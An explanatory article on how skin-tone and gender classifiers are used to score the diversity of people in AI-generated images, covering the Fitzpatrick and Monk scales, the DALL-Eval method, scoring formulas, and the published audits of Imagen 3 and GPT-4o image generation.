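# Skin-tone and gender-presentation classifiers as measures of diversity in AI-generated images

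## Generated people, skin tone, race and gender presentation

Skin-tone and gender-presentation classifiers are programs that sort pictures of people into fixed categories, such as lighter or darker skin, or man or woman. Developers of image generators and outside auditors use them to judge how varied the people in a generator's pictures are. They generate a large batch of pictures, run a classifier on it and combine the labels into a score. The score is easy to compute and to compare between models. How well it measures diversity depends on what the labels describe, and on how skin tone relates to race and appearance to gender.

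### What a generator adds to a prompt

The prompt "a doctor" does not give the doctor's gender, age or skin tone, but a text-to-image model can hardly leave these out of a photographic picture, which usually shows the person's face, hair and clothes. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) call this underspecification in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. They expected a model to fill in such details from correlations in its training data, so that the boss in "a boss addressing workers" might well be shown as a man.

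That was a prediction in a position paper, and later measurements support it only in part. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, generated 10,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a person" with SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. Their classifier labelled 47% of the people White, 33% Black, 5% Indian and 3% Asian, and 65% male. In a sample of 88,714 images from LAION-5B, the source of the model's training data, they found that 63% of the people were White and that men and women were about equally common. The generated images therefore had a smaller share of White people than the sample and a larger share of men. Copying the overall mix cannot explain that, although images with "person" in their captions may have a different mix. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) traced the lean towards men inside the model and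 found that gender-neutral prompts were closer to masculine prompts than to feminine ones at every internal stage of generation.

The default person differs between systems. In October 2022, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi generated 24 portraits of "a person" with each of three models for *A Friendly Face* (2023). DALL-E 2 tended to produce men, while Midjourney and an earlier Stable Diffusion tended to produce women. All three leaned towards lighter skin and younger faces. Twenty-four pictures per model is a small sample, but the disagreement with the SDXL result is a reason not to infer a single bias shared by all image generators from one prompt.

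The concern is the pattern across many pictures, since a single picture of a male doctor is not an error. There is some evidence that this pattern affects viewers. In a preregistered survey experiment, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki found that people who saw an inclusive set of generated faces showed less racial and gender bias afterwards, and that people who saw a non-inclusive set showed more. Telling participants that the faces were AI-generated made no detectable difference.

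A system can respond to an ambiguous prompt by returning a set of pictures that covers the possible readings, an approach Hutchinson and colleagues call "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". A request for "a boss" would then return pictures of many different people. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that it is hard to measure a set's diversity in a socially appropriate way and to decide which possibilities the set should cover.

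### Three meanings of diversity

People who call a generator's output diverse may mean that the images vary within one prompt, so that a hundred pictures of "a doctor" include women and men with many skin tones. They may mean that the images are balanced across many prompts, where only the totals need to be even. Or they may mean that the images resemble a population, such as the doctors of a particular country.

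Balance across prompts, variety within a prompt and resemblance to a population are different properties. A generator that draws every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman is balanced over the two prompts but has no gender variety within either. One that matches a workforce of nine men to every woman resembles its population but is far from even. Resemblance also requires somebody to choose the population. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki point out that users may object when the pictures underrepresent groups compared with the society they live in. Their own modified version of SDXL nevertheless aims at equal shares for six racial categories, which are unlikely to match any particular user's society. They describe equal shares as perhaps the most intuitive target and add that their technique would work with any other.

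An even count of racial labels also doesn't guarantee that the people within each category look different from one another. The same researchers found that SDXL depicted nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional dress.

### Labels with no person behind them

According to *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), a central difficulty for any audit is that generated images of fictional people have no inherent gender or ethnicity, while common definitions of diversity rest on the social categories of living people. An auditor can at least ask a real person whether a classifier labeled their photograph correctly, but with a generated figure there is no one to ask. Every label on a generated figure therefore describes how it looks to some viewer, or to software that learned from viewers' labels.

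Viewers do not always agree on a generated person's gender or skin colour. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi independently labelled portraits they had generated and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Across the three generators, kappa ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 for gender and from 0.54 to 0.64 for skin colour. The researchers attribute the gap partly to uneven lighting and partly to skin colour being a continuous range, which makes people near the borders between categories harder to label.

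Viewers can judge a generated figure's gender presentation, which is conveyed by cues such as hair, clothing and facial features. The figure has no gender identity, which is a person's own sense of their gender, and no sex, which is a classification by bodily characteristics. Its presentation may be mixed or unclear, so Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi allowed the answers "gender neutral" and "no gender information available" alongside male and female.

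Skin tone must also be distinguished from race. Race is a social classification whose categories and criteria differ between societies, and skin is only one of the cues people use in applying it. *Considerations for Physicians Treating Skin of Color*, a medical review, warns against conflating the two, because skin types vary widely within each racial group. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) distinguish true skin colour, which belongs to the body, from apparent skin colour, which also depends on illumination and any colour cast in the image. Software measures only the apparent colour in a picture, and a generated figure has no true skin colour. Thong and colleagues add that a scale from light to dark misses a second dimension, from red to yellow, on which two groups with a similar tone may differ.

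Colorism, the unequal treatment of people based on skin tone, occurs within races as well as between them, so an auditor may have good reason to measure skin tone in its own right and not only as a proxy for race.

### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

In 1975, the Harvard dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the older of the two commonly used scales to help doctors choose a dose of ultraviolet light for white patients with psoriasis, not to describe skin colour (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*, 2021). Doctors had chosen doses by hair and eye colour, and some fair-skinned patients had suffered toxic reactions. Fitzpatrick instead asked people how their skin responded to 45 to 60 minutes of midday summer sun in Boston. People who burned and peeled were type I, and those who did not burn and had a good tan a week later were type IV.

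The scale had no types for brown and black skin until 1986, when types V and VI were added. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* notes that types I to IV are based on the skin's response to ultraviolet light, while V and VI are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin. Thong, Joniak and Xiang cite a finding that up to half of dermatologists use the types to describe race and ethnicity.

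Sommers, Fargo and colleagues (2019), in *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment*, tested how well the types correspond to measured skin colour. They asked 446 women in Philadelphia and San Juan to choose the type that described them, and measured the lightness of the inner upper arm with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records reflected light. Lightness accounted for 60% of the variation in chosen type across the whole sample, but only about 5% among Black participants. The figure is lower partly because 71% of Black participants chose type VI, which left little variation to explain. That concentration in one type also makes it hard to use the types to tell darker tones apart. The study tested how women classified their own skin, which is a different task from labelling a picture.

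The Monk Skin Tone scale was designed as a scale of colour, with ten steps from light (1) to dark (10). Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies colorism, began developing it in 2019, according to Harvard University's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022). He chose the colours using fieldwork in the United States and Brazil. Google, which had been looking for an alternative to Fitzpatrick's types, released the scale publicly in May 2022 and named checking the diversity of search results among its uses.

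The Monk scale's ten steps are a compromise. Google's *A closer look at the research* explains that human raters could hardly use a 40-point scale reliably. In an interview with Simon in *Lives saved by sociologist's fix for skin tone bias*, Monk calls ten about the "breaking point" for consistent use. The main early evidence for the scale was a survey of 2,214 people in the United States, described in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, which compared it with Fitzpatrick's scale and a 40-shade cosmetics palette. Google reported that people felt better represented by Monk's ten steps than by Fitzpatrick's six types, and as well represented as by the beauty industry's larger ranges. This is evidence that Americans could find themselves on the scale, but it doesn't show whether raters or software can place a picture of someone else on the right step, or how well the scale fits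 people outside the United States.

### From photographs to generated faces

Skin type entered AI auditing largely through *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that labelled faces as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face a definitive Fitzpatrick skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", to reduce the effect of one-step errors in judging skin type from a photograph. The programs misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

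Buolamwini and Gebru recorded skin type instead of race for two main reasons. People within one racial category can look very different, so testing a program on lighter-skinned Black faces would reveal little about how it handles darker ones. Racial categories also vary between countries, and over time within a country. They considered skin type a more precise visual label, and it was plausibly linked to the failures under study because default camera settings favour lighter skin. They acknowledged that three of Fitzpatrick's six types can apply to people perceived as White, which leaves coarse categories for the rest of the world. The two gender labels recorded whether others would perceive someone as a woman or a man, based on names, titles and photographs. The companies' documentation did not make clear whether their own labels referred to gender identity or biological sex.

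In work on generated images, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi cite *Gender Shades* as best practice for labelling skin colour rather than race. Other researchers also measure skin tone but describe the results in terms of ethnicity or race. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) measures what it calls "ethnic bias" by sorting generated people into the six Fitzpatrick types. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) describes an earlier audit, DALL-Eval, as an evaluation of gender and racial biases, though that audit used the distribution of skin tones. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen skin type because they found race labels unstable, so reporting a count of skin tones as a finding about race undoes that decision.

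The move to generated images also changed how classifiers are used. *Gender Shades* tested them against labels assigned by people, whereas an automated audit of a generator relies on the classifier to assign the labels. Suppose a classifier mistook a third of darker-skinned women for men and made no other errors. It would label a batch of darker-skinned figures split evenly between women and men as two-thirds male, and the auditor would blame the generator. The error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru found are for 2017 products and are weak evidence about current classifiers, but unequal errors of this kind would distort a score whatever their size.

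### Proxies and construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things that no instrument can observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' methods to the study of fairness in computing. They call the thing being measured a construct. One of their examples is socioeconomic status, and the simplest way to measure it is to measure income instead, as a proxy. To treat a person's recorded income (*î*) as their status (*s*), a researcher must assume that actual income (*i*) captures status (*s = i*) and that the record is accurate (*î = i*). The first assumption fails for an artist with a large fortune and a small income, even if the records are accurate.

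An auditor may report a count of skin tones as a finding about race. That finding holds only if the classifier labels the skin tones in the pictures correctly and those skin tones track race. A more accurate classifier helps only with the first condition.

A poorly chosen proxy can harm people. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American health programmes that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs understated their needs. In one model that used this proxy, only 18% of the patients identified for extra help were Black.

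Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is said to capture. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree, and they divide it into seven aspects. The measurements should look plausible (face validity) and cover the whole concept (content validity). They should agree with sound measurements of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not pick up unrelated things (discriminant validity). They should help predict related facts (predictive validity) and support well-founded hypotheses about the concept (hypothesis validity). Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measurements. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to language models that grade the output of other models.

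A skin-tone score that changes when a generator only dims the lighting has a discriminant validity problem. Convergent validity is easy to overrate, since two classifiers may agree only because shadows cause the same errors in both. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about tools that predict reoffending. Those that all use arrests as a proxy for crime will tend to agree, and their agreement hides the weakness they share. Content validity is harder to establish when people understand a concept in more than one way, as they do diversity. In such cases, Jacobs and Wallach ask for a statement of which understanding the measurement follows. Reliability does not establish validity, because a score can be the same on every run and still measure the wrong thing.

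Anyone who treats a score built from skin-tone and gender labels as a measure of diversity takes the following for granted:

- The classifier gives a generated figure the gender label that human viewers would give it.
- The classifier places the figure's skin tone where human raters would place it, whatever the lighting or artistic style.
- Apparent skin tone can stand in for race.
- Two categories are enough to describe gender presentation.
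- The same scale and categories work across cultures.
- When a developer changes a generator and its score rises, the people in its pictures have become more diverse.
- An even spread over fixed categories is what people mean by diversity.

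## How an image becomes a diversity score

An automated audit needs a list of prompts, a way of labelling the people in the pictures, and a formula that reduces the labels to a number. *DALL-EVAL* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) describes all three in enough detail to follow a picture from prompt to score. The generators it tested (minDALL-E, Karlo and Stable Diffusion v1.4) are long out of date, but auditors still use the same kinds of labels and formulas.

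The method changed between versions of the paper. The first version sorted generated people by race. In the second, Cho and colleagues replaced race with skin tone on the ten-step Monk scale. They explained that race is a social and political concept, and that racial identity is not fixed or limited to one category, so a guess from appearance is likely to be wrong. That version averaged the colour of the skin pixels and picked the nearest Monk tone. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) recommends against this, because a pixel's value depends on the lighting as well as the skin. The version described here is the third, from 2023, which first tries to remove the effect of lighting.

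### Prompts and gender labels

Cho and colleagues wrote prompts such as "a person who works as a nurse" for 83 professions, and repeated each with "a man" and "a woman" in place of "a person". They added three prompts with no profession, for a total of 252. At nine images per prompt, each generator produced 2,268 images. The gender scores use only the prompts with "a person", since the others specify the gender.

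To label gender, the researchers asked BLIP-2, a vision-language model, about each image: "the person looks like a male or a female?" They used only two labels because, they argue, even people cannot reliably tell a wider range of genders from appearance alone. They preferred BLIP-2 to an older model, CLIP, partly because it correctly labelled 82% of a standard set of face photographs, compared with 66% for CLIP.

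On generated images, BLIP-2 agreed with one human expert 99.2% of the time. The expert skipped any image in which the person's gender could not reasonably be determined, so this rate applies only to people whose presentation was clear to that expert.

### Separating skin from light

Measuring skin tone takes more steps. A program first finds landmarks on the face, such as the eyes and mouth, and crops the picture around them. A second program, TRUST, then estimates the lighting and the albedo, which is the skin's colour without the effect of the lighting.

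A camera records the product of the light falling on the skin and the skin's albedo, the fraction of that light it reflects. A pixel with a brightness of 0.3 could show skin that reflects 60% of the light under a lamp at half strength, or skin that reflects 30% under a lamp at full strength. Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* that no method can separate light from albedo without strong assumptions. Earlier programs had mostly learned from light-skinned faces, so they tended to interpret a dark face as a light face that was dimly lit. Feng and colleagues' program, TRUST, also uses the rest of the scene to estimate how bright the light is.

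Feng and colleagues tested TRUST on pictures rendered from 206 head scans whose approximate albedo they knew. The version that DALL-Eval uses was off by an average of 13.87 degrees on the scale explained below. For the darkest skin, it was off by 18.21 degrees, while five of the six earlier methods were off by more than 45. TRUST is therefore a large improvement, but the test scenes were physically consistent. TRUST relies on the same light falling on everything in a picture, which may not be true of a generated image.

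### The Individual Typology Angle

DALL-Eval reduces the estimated albedo to one number, the Individual Typology Angle (ITA). The calculation uses a colour space called CIELAB, in which L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b* runs from blue to yellow:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

Lighter skin has a higher individual typology angle (ITA). Researchers usually divide the range at 55, 41, 28, 10 and −30 degrees. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) lists the six resulting categories as very light, light, intermediate, tan, brown and dark, and numbers them as skin types I to VI. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) incorrectly describes the Fitzpatrick scale as derived from ITA. Fitzpatrick's original types came from questions about sunburn and tanning.

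Dermatologists measure ITA with an instrument held against the skin, which supplies its own light. *Diversity in Faces* (2019) applied the formula to the pixels of photographs instead, because there was no practical way to measure each person's skin. The formula then picks up the exposure of the photograph. Take a face with a lightness of 70 and a yellowness of 18:

ITA = arctan((70 − 50) / 18) ≈ 48 degrees, which is "light"

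Now darken the same face to a lightness of 58:

ITA = arctan((58 − 50) / 18) ≈ 24 degrees, which is "tan"

The face's classification has skipped the intermediate category. This calculation holds yellowness fixed, but dimming the light would lower it too, to about 15.5. The angle would then be about 27 degrees, which is still tan. Reducing the light by only about a third produces this change, and a photographer would correct that difference without much thought.

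*Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) warns that ITA values from different studies are comparable only if researchers know the lighting and the measuring device and correct for them. A generated image has no measuring device, and its lighting can only be estimated. TRUST should undo much of the darkening in the example, but its average error of about 14 degrees is as wide as the "light" category.

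The angle also discards information. It omits redness and merges lightness and yellowness into a single value. *TrustSkin* (2025) therefore tests lightness and hue as an alternative, and *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) also accounts for hue when scoring generated people. ITA is still used, however. *True to Tone?* (2026), for example, uses it to compare photographs of people with their virtual doubles. One attraction is that software, unlike human raters, gives the same answer every time it processes the same picture.

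### From an angle to a Monk tone

In its last labelling step, DALL-Eval picks the Monk tone closest to the measured ITA. The ten tones are very unevenly spaced. Cheng (2024), in *Monastic Color Reproduction*, lists their CIELAB values and finds a colour difference of 23.4 between tones 5 and 6, but only 2.7 between tones 1 and 2. Putting these values into the ITA formula gives the angles below. The last column shows which faces would be assigned to each tone if the program picked the nearest angle.

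| Monk tone | L* | b* | ITA (degrees) | Faces matched to it (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 5.4 | 83 | above 82 |
| 2 | 92.3 | 7.3 | 80 | 76 to 82 |
| 3 | 93.1 | 14.2 | 72 | 68 to 76 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 17.7 | 65 | 58 to 68 |
| 5 | 77.9 | 23.1 | 50 | 31 to 58 |
| 6 | 55.1 | 26.7 | 11 | −5 to 31 |
| 7 | 42.5 | 20.5 | −20 | −38 to −5 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 13.3 | −55 | −67 to −38 |
| 9 | 21.1 | 6.0 | −78 | −81 to −67 |
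| 10 | 14.6 | 3.5 | −84 | below −81 |

Tones 5 and 6 cover every face that dermatologists would call light, intermediate or tan, and some that they would call brown. The face in the worked example moves from tone 5 to tone 6 when it darkens. A face needs an angle above 68 degrees, well into the "very light" category, to reach tone 3.

*INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same crowding when matching colours by distance in RGB, the red, green and blue values that screens use. Most faces in its example were matched to tone 6, whatever the people looked like. The paper lists DALL-Eval among the methods that correct for lighting but not for the scale's uneven spacing.

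### Average tones near 5

Cho and colleagues found almost the same average skin tone for every generator they tested: 5.19 for minDALL-E, 5.13 for Karlo and 5.14 for Stable Diffusion. The averages also hardly differed between professions. Stable Diffusion's images of judges averaged 5.04 and its images of farmers 5.92, and no profession averaged below 5.0 for any generator. Cho and colleagues concluded that the models had marginalised very light and very dark skin.

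The labelling method alone could have produced much of this pattern. The average is often 5.0 and never lower, which suggests that the program almost never chose tones 1 to 4. A matching rule that sends most light faces to tone 5 would explain this. The pictures themselves are a less likely cause, because other researchers found that generators of the same period tended to produce lighter skin.

The paper's own comparison with human labels adds to the doubt. Two annotators first practised on example photographs for the Monk scale, where their labels differed from the reference labels by 0.61 tones on average. They then labelled 78 images from Stable Diffusion, and the program's labels differed from theirs by 2.25 tones on average. The program chose the same tone for 3.39% of the images and came within one tone for 25.42%. These percentages fit a total of 59 images, so the program may have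 found no usable face in the rest. If the total was 59, the most common result was a miss of exactly three tones, which happened for 26 faces. Cho and colleagues describe their automated methods as highly correlated with human evaluation. This is fair for the gender labels on clear faces, but these figures do not support it for skin tone.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that people don't simply match a face to the nearest flat colour on the scale. Google also publishes the tones as shaded spheres, and Cheng found that the sphere for tone 1 contains 1,075 colours, which match tones 1 to 6. Someone who learned the scale from photographs may reasonably assign tone 2 to a face whose pixels are closest to the flat colour of tone 5.

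None of this proves that the generators produced a wide range of skin tones. The comparison gives the distances between the human labels and the program's labels, but not where on the scale the human labels fell. If the annotators placed nearly all the faces at tones 2 and 3, the range was narrow and the program only put it in the wrong place. If they spread the faces from 2 to 8, the program missed real variety. The comparison also covers only one of the three generators. To find out how wide the range was, an auditor would need human labels for a sample from every generator, or a test of the same program on photographs of people whose tones are known and cover the whole scale.

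### The formulas

Once every image has a label, the auditor works out the share of images in each category. DALL-Eval summarises the shares with the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average distance from an even split. With *N* categories, where *p* is the share of each one:

MAD = (sum of |*p* − 1/*N*| over all categories) / *N*

If all the images have the same one of ten skin tones, that tone's share is 0.9 above the even share of 0.1, and the other nine shares are 0.1 below it. The MAD is (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.18, the worst possible score for ten categories. If two tones have half the images each, the MAD is (2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.16. An even spread scores 0. With two categories, as for gender, the worst score is 0.5, so a gender MAD and a skin-tone MAD are not on the same scale.

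Shannon entropy is the other common summary. It adds up −*p* log *p* over the categories and divides by log *N*, so that 0 means all the images are in one category and 1 means an even spread. The two measures can disagree about the same images:

| Spread over ten Monk tones | MAD | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All in tone 5 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 90% in tone 5, 10% in tone 6 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Half in tone 5, half in tone 6 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
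| Half in tone 1, half in tone 10 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 10% in every tone | 0 | 1 |

MAD gives a 90–10 split between two categories the same score as an equal split, because moving images from one category to the other leaves the total deviation unchanged as long as both keep at least their even share. Entropy gives the two splits different scores. Neither measure takes the order of the tones into account, so a set of people with two neighbouring mid-range tones scores the same as a set with the lightest and darkest tones on the scale.

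The three generators had skin-tone MADs of 0.1687 to 0.1707, close to the worst possible value. With nine images per prompt, any tone that appears has a share of at least one ninth, which is just over 0.1. The MAD for a prompt then depends only on how many different tones appear, and each additional tone lowers it by 0.02. If Cho and colleagues averaged this score over prompts, as they did for gender, the generators produced an average of about one and a half different tones per prompt.

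Other scores rescale the same sum of deviations. Jin and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value, so that 1 is always the worst score. They gave Stable Diffusion v1.4 a score of 0.497 for skin tone, whereas DALL-Eval's result for the same generator is 94% of its maximum. They used a different classifier, different prompts and five bands of tones, so the gap has several possible causes. But their middle band consists of tones 5 and 6, so the score would have been 1 if their classifier had also put everyone at those two tones.

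A simpler measure is the share of homogeneous prompts, those for which every image falls in the same category. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on the number of images generated per prompt. If a generator draws a man nine times out of ten for some prompt, a batch of nine images will be all male or all female about 39% of the time, while a batch of 100 almost never will be. Two developers' figures are comparable only if they generated the same number of images per prompt.

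### Pooled and per-prompt scores

An auditor can pool the images from all prompts and calculate one score, or score each prompt separately and average the results. Suppose a generator produces only images of men for five prompts, such as "a plumber", and only images of women for five others, such as "a nurse". With nine images per prompt, the pool contains 45 men and 45 women, so it gets a perfect result, with a MAD of 0 and an entropy of 1. Scored separately, every prompt gets the worst possible result, with a MAD of 0.5 and an entropy of 0, and all ten prompts are homogeneous.

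The pooled score measures balance across all prompts, while the per-prompt score measures variety within a single prompt, which is all that a person asking for pictures of a plumber sees. If each prompt has the same number of images, the pooled score is always at least as good as the average per-prompt score, because a surplus of men under one prompt can cancel a surplus of women under another.

This happens in DALL-Eval's own results. Cho and colleagues give the average gender for each profession, from −1 (all male) to +1 (all female). The pooled MAD and the number of single-gender professions in this table follow from those averages:

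| Generator | Average gender | Pooled MAD | Per-prompt MAD | Professions with one gender only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minDALL-E | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.198 | 3 of 83 |
| Karlo | −0.22 | 0.11 | 0.355 | 33 of 83 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | −0.42 | 0.21 | 0.362 | 41 of 83 |

Karlo has the best pooled score, slightly ahead of minDALL-E. But Karlo's images showed only one gender for 33 professions, including only women as receptionists and only men as electricians, while minDALL-E's did so for three. Scoring each prompt separately instead of pooling the images would therefore reverse the two generators' ranking.

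Small batches bias per-prompt MAD upward. Nine images cannot divide evenly between two genders, and chance makes most batches more uneven than five to four. A generator that chose each person's gender by tossing a fair coin would have an average per-prompt MAD of about 0.14, not 0. Compared with that baseline, minDALL-E's 0.198 is a fairly mild imbalance.

### What binning assumes

Auditors often merge the ten Monk tones into a few bands, which is reasonable because neighbouring tones are hard to tell apart. Jin and colleagues write that industry practitioners accept an error of one tone in either direction, and Buolamwini and Gebru merged Fitzpatrick's six types into two groups for a similar reason. Merging makes small errors harmless in the middle of a band but not near its edge, where, as *TrustSkin* points out, a slight change in lighting can move a face into another group.

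Binning treats all differences within a band as irrelevant and any difference across an edge as a full change of category. The position of the edges can then decide the result. Take a set of people of whom half are at tone 5 and half at tone 6:

- On all ten tones, the entropy is 0.30.
- In four bands (1–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–10), it is 0.50.
- In three bands (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10), it is 0.
- In two halves (1–5 and 6–10), it is 1.

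The pictures are the same however the tones are grouped. An auditor who merges tones should at least also report the ten-tone counts, so readers can see how much of the score depends on where the boundaries between groups fall.

### What a uniform target assumes

MAD and entropy both give their best score to an even spread, so anyone who uses them in this form is treating equal shares as the target. Jin and colleagues define their score for any reference distribution, including official population statistics, but use equal shares in their tests. They count a group as fairly represented if its share is within 20% of the target, which for five bands means between 16% and 24% of the images.

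Equal shares are easy to interpret for gender, but for skin tone the target also depends on where a scale's designers put its steps. An even spread over the Monk scale requires 30% of people to have tones 1 to 3, which are close together and have lightness values above 92. Cheng notes that ordinary copy paper has a lightness below 94. He also compared the scale with 3,840 skin measurements from Caucasian, Chinese, Kurdish and Thai people, and found that the two did not align well. This is a reason to doubt that each step represents a similar share of humanity, although the measurements leave out many populations with darker skin and so cannot show what the right shares would be.

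Uniform targets on two skin-tone scales can also conflict. Suppose a generator produced exactly 10% of its people in each of the ten Monk colours, which gives the maximum entropy of 1. Sorted into the six ITA categories, the same people would be 40% very light, 10% light, 0% intermediate, 10% tan, 10% brown and 30% dark. Their entropy would fall to 0.79, and a developer who used ITA categories would conclude that the generator needed correcting.

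## Audits of released image generators

Google and OpenAI have published classifier-based diversity scores for their own image generators, and independent researchers have audited products from both companies. Most of the results include no comparison of the labels with human judgements of the same pictures. Readers can still check the results for consistency, because several audits label the same pictures in two ways or give both pooled and per-prompt figures.

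### Google's two evaluations of Imagen 3

*Imagen 3* (Imagen 3 Team, Google, 2024) compares the generator of that name with its predecessor, Imagen 2. Both models are now old, but Google evaluated them twice with different prompts, which few developers have done in public. The first evaluation, during development, used generic prompts that asked for people. Classifiers sorted the people into masculine or feminine, under or over 30, and four bands of Monk skin tones. For the second, a separate team, informing the release decision, generated 100 images for each of 140 professions.

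| Label | Generic prompts, Imagen 2 | Generic prompts, Imagen 3 | Professions, Imagen 2 | Professions, Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk tones 1–3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 71% | 59% |
| Monk tones 4–6 | 21.9% | 18.1% | 24% | 27% |
| Monk tones 7–8 | 8.1% | 16.7% | 5% | 13% |
| Monk tones 9–10 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Feminine | 32.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 36% |

The share of people in the lightest skin-tone band was lower for Imagen 3 than for Imagen 2, by 5.6 percentage points with generic prompts and by 12 with profession prompts. The share at tones 7 and 8 at least doubled in both evaluations. The share at tones 4 to 6 fell with generic prompts but rose with profession prompts.

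Pooled entropy over the four bands, calculated from these shares, rose from 0.60 with Imagen 2 to 0.69 with Imagen 3 for generic prompts, and from 0.53 to 0.68 for professions. Imagen 3 scored about the same on both sets, so the gain was larger for professions mainly because Imagen 2 scored lower on them.

Very dark skin (tones 9 and 10) remained almost absent, at 0.3%, or about 42 of the 14,000 profession images. An even spread over the ten tones would put 20% of people at those two tones. A classifier's treatment of lighting could determine whether it ever assigns tones this dark. The Imagen 3 Team gives no error rates for its classifiers alongside these results, so mislabeling could explain part of the shortage.

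In the gender results, the pooled measure changed much less than the per-prompt measure. With generic prompts, the masculine share of images fell from 67.3% to 62.5%, while the share of prompts that produced only one gender fell from 50% to 15.5%. The Imagen 3 Team reported the per-prompt measure because a biased model can look balanced in pooled results when the list has equal numbers of stereotypically masculine and feminine prompts.

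A single exception stops a prompt from counting as homogeneous, so a change from 20 men to 19 men and one woman is a full success on this measure but barely changes the pooled share. The measure also depends on the number of images per prompt, which the Imagen 3 Team does not state for the generic prompts. If both models generated the same number of images per prompt, the fall from 50% to 15.5% is good evidence that fewer prompts produced images of only one gender, but it is little evidence of how mixed the images from the other prompts were.

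The other two attributes changed less. The share of prompts whose images showed only one band of skin tones fell from 25.9% to 19.7%, and the share showing only one age group fell from 36.2% to 25.9%. Across all prompts combined, however, the age distribution became slightly less even, as the share of people labelled under 30 rose from 55.6% to 58.2%.

The feminine share for the professions covers only images "with confident gender". Google does not say how many images it left out. If it left out one in ten, the feminine share of all the images could be from 32% to 42%. Androgynous people are probably more common among the omitted images than among the rest, so drawing more of them would not raise a generator's measured diversity.

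The same evaluation found that 86% of the people labelled feminine looked under 35, compared with 60% of those labelled masculine. Scoring each attribute separately would not detect this kind of difference, because a generator could produce an even split by gender and an even split by age while still showing the women as young and the men as old.

### Race and skin tone in OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) is more informative about proxies because OpenAI labelled race as well as skin tone. It compares GPT-4o's built-in image generator, which OpenAI calls 4o image generation, with the older DALL·E 3. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, asking for either an individual, such as "a doctor", or a group, such as three construction workers.

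For race, OpenAI cites FairFace, a dataset of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. For skin tone, it cites the Monk scale but reports four bands without saying which Monk tones each band includes.

| Label | Individuals, DALL·E 3 | Individuals, 4o | Groups, DALL·E 3 | Groups, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
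| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The classifier labelled 19% of the individuals from 4o image generation Black but only 12% dark-skinned. If each picture received one race label and one skin-tone label, at least 7% of the individuals were labelled Black with light or medium skin, which is more than a third of those labelled Black. Similarly, 67% were labelled White but only 59% light-skinned, so at least 8% were labelled White with medium or dark skin. Rounding in the published figures could change the 7% and 8% results by up to a percentage point each.

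Both overlaps can be at their minimum at the same time only if everyone with dark skin is Black, everyone with light skin is White, and the remaining 14% (East Asian, Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern) all have medium skin. A single light-skinned East Asian person or dark-skinned Indian person would increase one of the overlaps, so the real overlaps are probably larger.

These mismatches aren't necessarily mistakes, since many Black people have medium skin, but the choice of measure affects the result. An auditor who had only the skin-tone labels and read "dark" as "Black" would have reported 12% instead of the 19% based on the race labels.

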